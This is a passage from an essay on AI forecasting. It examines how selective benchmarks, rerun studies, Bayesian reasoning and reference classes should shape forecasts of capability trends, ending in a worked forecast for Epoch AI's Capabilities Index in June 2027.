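Anthropic's curve gives this reading some support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies test on different code, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. OpenAI's stall is weaker evidence about the field than a stall at both companies would be.

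Even results on a fixed measure can be published selectively. OpenAI has tracked its loss privately since at least 2019 but published the figures in November 2026, after the steepest fall on record. Pachocki gave a different reason for publishing, the need for shared safety standards. There is no sign that OpenAI picked the date to make the curve look dramatic, but selection can occur without that intent because companies with flat curves have less to announce.

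### Searching for jumps

AI Impacts set out to find discontinuities. Its researchers collected candidates from their own reading and from the public, offering small bounties for good examples. For each one, they then found data on the relevant trend and measured the jump against it.

Researchers found ten events that clearly produced more than a century of progress at once on at least one measure. None was an advance in AI. The ten included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and a high-temperature superconductor discovered in 1987.

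A collection made by asking people for examples of sudden progress over-represents jumps, so it can't show how often an ordinary trend breaks. It is more useful for showing that very large jumps occur and what they tend to look like.

Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar, because the first bombs were extremely expensive. A historian interested in military budgets would therefore have charted 1945 quite differently from one interested in what a single aircraft could carry.

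### Old methods run again

When a field has no series measured the same way throughout, researchers can make one by retesting old methods under the same conditions as new ones. Several groups did this around 2019 and 2020 and found much less progress than the original papers had claimed. The studies are careful, though the journalism about them was rather gloomy.

Davis Blalock and colleagues at MIT studied pruning, which removes unneeded connections from a neural network so that it needs less computation to run. They gathered results from 81 papers and pruned hundreds of networks themselves. According to a news report published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, they found no clear evidence of improvement over ten years. Blalock said that after fifty papers "it wasn't obvious what the state of the art even was". Many of the papers had compared their method with only one earlier method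 or none, so nobody could tell how much pruning had improved.

Metric learning methods train a network to place similar images close together, and papers had reported large gains for more than a decade. Kevin Musgrave and colleagues compared a dozen of these methods with the same network and equal tuning, and found that accuracy had barely improved since 2006. Much of the apparent progress had come from newer papers using better underlying networks. Some papers had also chosen their settings based on results on the test data.

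In 2019, researchers tried to reproduce 18 neural methods for recommendation systems, which suggest items such as films. They succeeded with only seven, and well-tuned simpler methods beat six of those. The 11 they could not reproduce are missing from this comparison for the same reason that vanished expert systems were missing from Gill's survey.

A series of small reported gains can easily look like smooth progress. Suppose ten papers over ten years each report beating the same badly tuned baseline by 5%. A reader who assumes that each paper improved on the previous one will expect a total gain of 63%, spread evenly over the decade. The true gain may be 5%, all of it in the first year. This can happen even if every published number is accurate and no benchmark disappears.

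Search engines are the best example of real progress following a period of only apparent progress. A 2019 analysis of methods for ranking documents found that the best result on a widely used collection of news articles dated from 2009, even though many later papers had claimed improvements. Jimmy Lin, who worked on the analysis, had publicly criticized the "neural hype" in the field. Later that year he published *The Neural Hype, Justified! A Recantation*, because methods built on pretrained transformers had produced gains that held up against strong baselines.

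Rerunning old methods gives them modern tuning and hardware that their inventors lacked, so it can understate how much better the new methods were for people at the time. These studies also cover narrow topics where researchers suspected a problem. A broader successor, Patel and Han's 2026 retraining experiment, did find substantial gains. They couldn't compare their models by loss on a fixed text, because it would have resembled some models' training data more than others', so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks.

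Another recent series, the NanoGPT speedrun, fixes the goal in advance. Since May 2024, people have competed to train a small language model to a set loss on a set dataset, using eight Nvidia chips. The record time fell from 45 minutes to about 5 by November 2024 and about 3 by January 2025, then improved much more slowly. Even here, only successful ideas enter the record, as 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* notes in its summary of an April 2026 analysis by METR, and nobody knows how many attempts each record took.

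### Single tests and averages

The fixed series show more breaks than the long charts, as the selection objection predicts, but averaging could also produce this difference without any selection. Suppose ten abilities each stay flat except for one jump of 30 points, and one of them jumps each year for ten years. Their average rises by exactly 3 points every year, even though nobody has dropped a benchmark or hidden a stall. For someone interested in AI in general, the smooth line is correct.

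Averaging smooths out jumps only when they come at different times. Deep learning led to rapid progress in speech recognition, Go and protein structure prediction, but in different years. Reasoning models brought gains in mathematics and programming at almost the same time, and progress sped up on most of Epoch AI's measures. As AI companies come to rely on one general system for everything, a stall or a leap in that system is likely to affect many abilities at once, and averages will hide less of it.

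The stalls are probably the more important finding for a forecaster. Scores on hard protein targets and on document ranking improved little for about ten years, and speech recognition slowed for several years. In each case, progress sped up after a new driver took hold. But the wait for one can last several years even when many people are working on the problem, which counts against the idea that effort alone keeps progress smooth.

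| Series | Driver switch | Break in level? | Break in slope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Stockfish ratings | Hand-written to neural evaluation, 2020 | Yes, about two years | No clear change |
| Go ratings | Monte Carlo search alone to search with deep networks, 2015 | Yes, about four years | Yes, steeper until the series ended |
| Protein structure, hardest targets | Earlier methods to deep learning, by 2018 | Yes, large gains in 2018 and 2020 | Yes, after ten nearly flat years |
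| Speech, IBM's Switchboard error rates | Older statistical models to deep networks, from 2011 | None visible | Yes, slower after 2004 and faster by 2015 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Larger training runs to reinforcement learning for reasoning, 2024 | No | Not at the switch, but about seven times steeper from February 2026 |

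## How far a smooth record should move a forecast

Series that use one measure throughout have more breaks than the long charts do, so a forecaster shouldn't take a smooth chart at face value. The chart may still be useful evidence, depending on how much more likely it is to be smooth if changes in what drives progress are harmless than if they disrupt trends.

### The calculation

Call switches harmless if they rarely cause a break and disruptive if they often do, whether the break is a stall or a leap. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking the two equally likely. Suppose also that AI's history would run smoothly with probability 0.8 if switches are harmless and 0.2 if they are disruptive. On learning that the history was smooth, the forecaster can apply Bayes' rule:

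P(harmless | smooth history) = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

But the forecaster has seen only a record of the history. Let k be the share of uneven histories that look smooth on the charts, because people dropped stuck benchmarks, picked tidy metrics or forgot failed methods. Then

P(smooth record | harmless) = 0.8 + 0.2k

P(smooth record | disruptive) = 0.2 + 0.8k

If k is 75%, these come to 0.95 and 0.80, and the same smooth chart raises the forecaster's confidence from 50% to only 54%.

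| Uneven histories that look smooth (k) | Smooth record if harmless | Smooth record if disruptive | Probability that switches are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 25% | 0.85 | 0.40 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 75% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 52% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

A smooth chart stops being evidence only when every uneven history looks smooth (k = 100%), but it loses two-thirds of its effect by k = 50%. Nobody has measured k. To estimate it, someone would have to recover the full history of many research areas and count how many of the uneven ones had smooth published charts. The studies that reran old pruning and ranking methods are a start, though they cover only a few suspect topics.

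In this model, a visible break is equally strong evidence whatever the value of k. An uneven record is four times as likely if switches are disruptive as if they are harmless, because record-keeping removes the same share of uneven histories in both cases. With k at 75%, a forecaster who saw one smooth record and one uneven record, and treated them as independent, would be only 23% confident that switches are harmless.

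That assumes record-keeping never creates a false break, which is too generous, since harsh scoring and bad joins can both create one. If a quarter of smooth histories also looked uneven, the probability of a smooth record would be 0.75 whether the real history was smooth or uneven, so the record would give no information about which it was.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, argues that confidence should rise when several independent trend lines agree. With k at 75%, eight independent smooth charts would together bring the forecaster back to 80%. But AI charts mostly cover the same models and often the same kinds of task. Lewis also warns that Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon may share a measurement flaw, in which case the second chart adds little to the first.

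Correcting for selection lowers the probability that switches are harmless from 80% to 54%, but it changes a forecast by less than that. Suppose the next switch has a 10% chance of causing a break if switches are harmless and a 60% chance if they are disruptive. A forecaster who had seen no chart would put the risk of a break at 35%. A forecaster who took the smooth chart at face value would put it at 20%, and one who corrected for selection would put it at 33%.

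### Many attempts at once

Someone can accept all this and still trust the trend for other reasons. Defenders of extrapolation usually point out that many groups are trying different approaches at once, so the field doesn't depend on any one of them. These parallel efforts also affect how long the flat stretches between drivers of progress should last, which the model of overlapping S-curves doesn't specify.

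If n independent approaches each have a chance p of succeeding in any year, the chance that none succeeds within T years is

(1 − p)^(n × T)

The table uses a 10% yearly chance for each approach and a wait of three years. The last column adds a 20% chance that a single obstacle, such as a shortage of computing power, blocks all the approaches for those three years.

| Approaches | Chance of waiting over three years | With a possible shared obstacle |
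|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 78% |
| 5 | 21% | 36% |
| 10 | 4% | 23% |

Having five approaches instead of one makes a long wait much less likely. If the approaches might share an obstacle, going from five to ten helps less, and no number of approaches can bring the risk of a long wait below 20%. The argument therefore depends heavily on how different the approaches are.

Defenders add that money and talent move to whatever works. This is probably true, but it partly weakens the argument from parallel attempts, because the same incentives draw people away from other methods while one is ahead. If ten approaches have dwindled to five by the time the leader stalls, the chance of a long wait, as calculated in the table, rises from 23% to 36%. Companies can fund new approaches after the stall, but those will take time to mature.

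### The record of extrapolation

Forecasters have often done well by extending a trend without knowing what would drive it next. Defenders of this approach argue, plausibly, that obstacles to the current method are easy to see, while the ways around them often haven't been invented yet. People who reason from the drivers they can name will therefore tend to expect a slowdown too soon.

But people remember extrapolated trends that continued much better than ones that broke. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* defends extrapolation partly by citing Moore's Law, which is famous because it lasted. Spain's economy had grown for about fifteen years before the financial crisis, and anyone who projected another decade of that growth in 2009 would have been badly wrong, but that trend did not become famous. Like a list of successful driver switches, a list of well-known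 trends that continued leaves out the failures.

Farmer and Lafond's test of extrapolation is fairer because it used every past date instead of the forecasts people remembered. Extrapolation did reasonably well, but the test covered only technologies that had improved over the whole record.

Some collections of past forecasts favour the ones that failed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which experienced forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on the mathematics benchmark MATH by June 2022. Many of them thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but progress was much faster than they expected. The forecasters guessed too low again in the follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts guessed even lower. These are good examples of excessive caution, but they appear in a discussion of how AI has surprised people, where forecasts that came true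 would be out of place.

The same discussion includes a misleading trend. Scores on one difficult benchmark rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, and many people concluded that meaningful progress would take years. Extending those scores in a straight line would have led to the same wrong conclusion.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index allows a comparison between extrapolating within one driver and extrapolating across a switch. Take the reasoning models that a forecaster could have seen by 7 August 2025. The record had gone from 136.6 for o1-mini to 150 for GPT-5 in 329 days. Extending that pace gives the following forecasts:

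| Model | Release | Forecast from August 2025 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.5 |

Extrapolating the trend from before reasoning models, by contrast, gave a forecast for June 2026 that was more than 18 points too low. Extrapolation worked extremely well until the source of progress changed.

The perfect match is partly luck. A forecaster who waited two months and used GPT-5 Pro's 150.3 as the latest point would have predicted 158.9 for June, missing by 3.6 points. A single index with one switch can't show how well extrapolation works in general. Ho and colleagues, using an earlier version of the same scale, judged that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been only slightly too low, but they wrote in late 2025, when the gap had had less time to grow.

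Forecasts that name a driver of progress can also be wrong. In the AI 2027 scenario, for example, the driver is AI systems speeding up AI research. In August 2025 tdo noted that the scenario's trend required a score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench by the end of the month, but the best so far was 75%. Fifteen months later the scenario looked too slow on another measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a METR report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and puts the finding several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. Someone who wanted to praise or dismiss the scenario could pick the measure that suited them.

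### What four switches can show

The usual history has only four driver switches, and even if all four were smooth, they would be weak evidence that disruptions are rare. If half of all switches disrupted trends, the chance of four smooth ones would still be about 6%. If 30% did, the chance would be 24%. To rule out a disruption rate of one in ten at the usual 5% standard, a forecaster would need 29 smooth switches in a row. Laplace's rule gives a more encouraging estimate after four successes because it starts by assuming that high success rates are as likely as low ones.

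The four switches weren't fully independent either. Larger training runs and reinforcement learning for reasoning both built on deep neural networks, used much the same chips and happened largely at the same few companies. A future switch away from neural networks might resemble these switches less than they resemble each other.

A forecaster also needs to know how long the gaps between drivers last, but there is even less evidence about this. Some of the series measured the same way throughout were nearly flat for ten years, while the Capabilities Index shows no visible pause at the switch to reasoning models. Because these gaps range from zero to ten years, they are consistent with almost any forecast.

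The risk grows with the length of the forecast. If each switch has a 33% chance of causing a break and the breaks are independent, a trend has a 67% chance of surviving one switch and a 30% chance of surviving three. A forecast for next year may not span any switches, while a forecast for 2040 probably spans several.

### Reference class tennis

Because AI has had so few switches, forecasters look elsewhere for a reference class, which is the set of similar past cases from which they take a frequency. The method works best when the past cases resemble the new one about as closely as they resemble each other, as when the new case is the construction of one more school. People disagree about what advanced AI resembles.

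*The Outside View isn’t magic* calls disputes over whether an example belongs in a reference class "reference class tennis". Astral Codex Ten parodies these disputes with one person who says that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and another who says that it will be fast because it is powerful, like a tiger.

The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano is a hard example because both men were trying to avoid trading historical cases that favored their own views. Astral Codex Ten lists six preferred cases for each man. Yudkowsky's, which include Bitcoin, AlphaGo and the evolution of humans from apes, suggest that sudden change is normal, while Christiano's, which include chess engines, ships and the Industrial Revolution, suggest that it is rare.

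Pooling the two lists would give a frequency of 50%, but that number only reflects how many cases each man put forward, and neither was trying to list every technology. If Yudkowsky had thought of six more examples, the frequency would be 67%.

Some of the examples could also be reclassified. AlphaGo counts as smooth by AI Impacts' ten-year standard, while the ships Christiano cites include the *Great Eastern*, which was centuries ahead of one fitted trend. Two people could therefore agree on the list of examples and still disagree about how often jumps occur.

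Yudkowsky concluded in 2013 that the available analogies contradicted each other too much to settle the matter, and that forecasters should reason about how AI itself works. He has a point, but forecasters can also choose which mechanism to emphasize, much as they can choose among analogies. He also kept using the comparison with apes.

A better remedy is to write down a rule for choosing cases before looking at outcomes, then include every case that fits. One such rule might be "every task with at least five years of public results both before and after a change in the leading method". Chess and Go would both qualify, regardless of which view they supported. The rule would still miss fields where no new method ever took over, so a forecaster interested in stalls would need a second set of cases, such as every approach named as promising in the textbooks of a given year.

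The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommends using several reference classes. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023), he says that if their statistics roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster should think some more. Agreement is less reassuring when all the classes leave out failures in the same way.

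### A corrected forecast

Suppose a forecaster in June 2026 wants to predict the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in June 2027. The highest score so far is 162.5, and it has been rising by about 14 points a year.

The forecaster should first specify the metric. Costa (2026) argues in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a measurement system, including how it links one test to another. Epoch AI may change the index's benchmarks or refit old scores, so the forecaster should name the June 2026 version. The forecaster should also state how to resolve the forecast if Epoch AI never tests the leading model. Such a rule matters even more for forecasts of METR's time horizon, because METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

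Epoch AI's April report shows how to choose a method with less hindsight. Its analysts fitted eight curves to early data, scored each on later data and repeated the test as more results came in. They had decided beforehand that errors over the next six months would count most. Some hindsight remained, because one curve had a separate line for reasoning models, which nobody in early 2024 would have thought to include.

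The estimated chances of a stall and of a speed-up depend on the reference class. The series measured the same way throughout together cover about 54 years and contain roughly two slowdowns and five speed-ups or jumps, or 4% a year for slowdowns and 9% for speed-ups or jumps. The Capabilities Index had no slowdowns and one speed-up in a little over three years, or 0% a year for slowdowns and about 31% for speed-ups.

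The two classes disagree, so a forecaster has to use judgement. The first class contains single tasks, some of them famous for their jumps, and much of it comes from decades when drivers lasted longer. The second is closer to the question but contains only one event. A forecaster might put the chance of a speed-up at 20%. Slowdowns are the cases most likely to be missing from both classes, so 10% might be reasonable for a stall, which is more than twice the higher of the two counts.

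| Outcome | Probability | Average gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 70% | 14 points | 3 points |
| Stall | 10% | 4 points | 2 points |
| Speed-up or jump | 20% | 28 points | 5 points |

The 28-point gain assumes that the pace doubles, which is a slightly smaller increase than the one seen with reasoning models. The spreads are guesses, though the 3-point spread is close to the 3.6-point miss in the earlier example.

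| Forecast for June 2027 | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 176.5 | 172.7 to 180.3 |
| With a possible stall or speed-up | 177.0 | 169.5 to 190.5 |

The correction hardly moves the median but makes the interval almost three times as wide. If the corrected forecast is right, the trend-only interval has about a 56% chance of containing the result, instead of the stated 80%. This matters to anyone whose plans would fail at 168 or at 190.

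### Why the forecast needn't be slower

The average gain in the corrected forecast is 15.8 points, slightly more than the plain trend's 14. Dropping a stuck benchmark can leave leaps as well as stalls out of a smooth chart of AI, so allowing for selection doesn't necessarily lower the forecast. People often assume it should, as it does for mutual funds, where the missing funds mostly did badly.

A stall can make later progress faster, as gw suggests happened with OpenAI's loss in 2026. If this is common, a flat stretch should lower a forecaster's estimate for next year more than their estimate for five years ahead.

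Cotra's forecast for METR's time horizon shows that a forecast can be too low even when it is above the trend. In January, her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20, but she thought growth might have sped up. By early March she was guessing more than 100 hours. She had been right to depart from the trend, but her median and the upper end of her interval were too low.

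The result depends on the probabilities. With a 25% chance of a stall and a 5% chance of a speed-up, the average gain would fall to 12.2 points. A forecaster would need a specific reason for those figures, such as a coming shortage of chips or a lack of promising methods below the frontier. Evidence can also favor a speed-up. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the change to AI's help with research, according to the same summary. A late switch to reinforcement learning might explain part of the increase, but a forecaster who accepted METR's explanation would raise the chance of a further speed-up above 20%.
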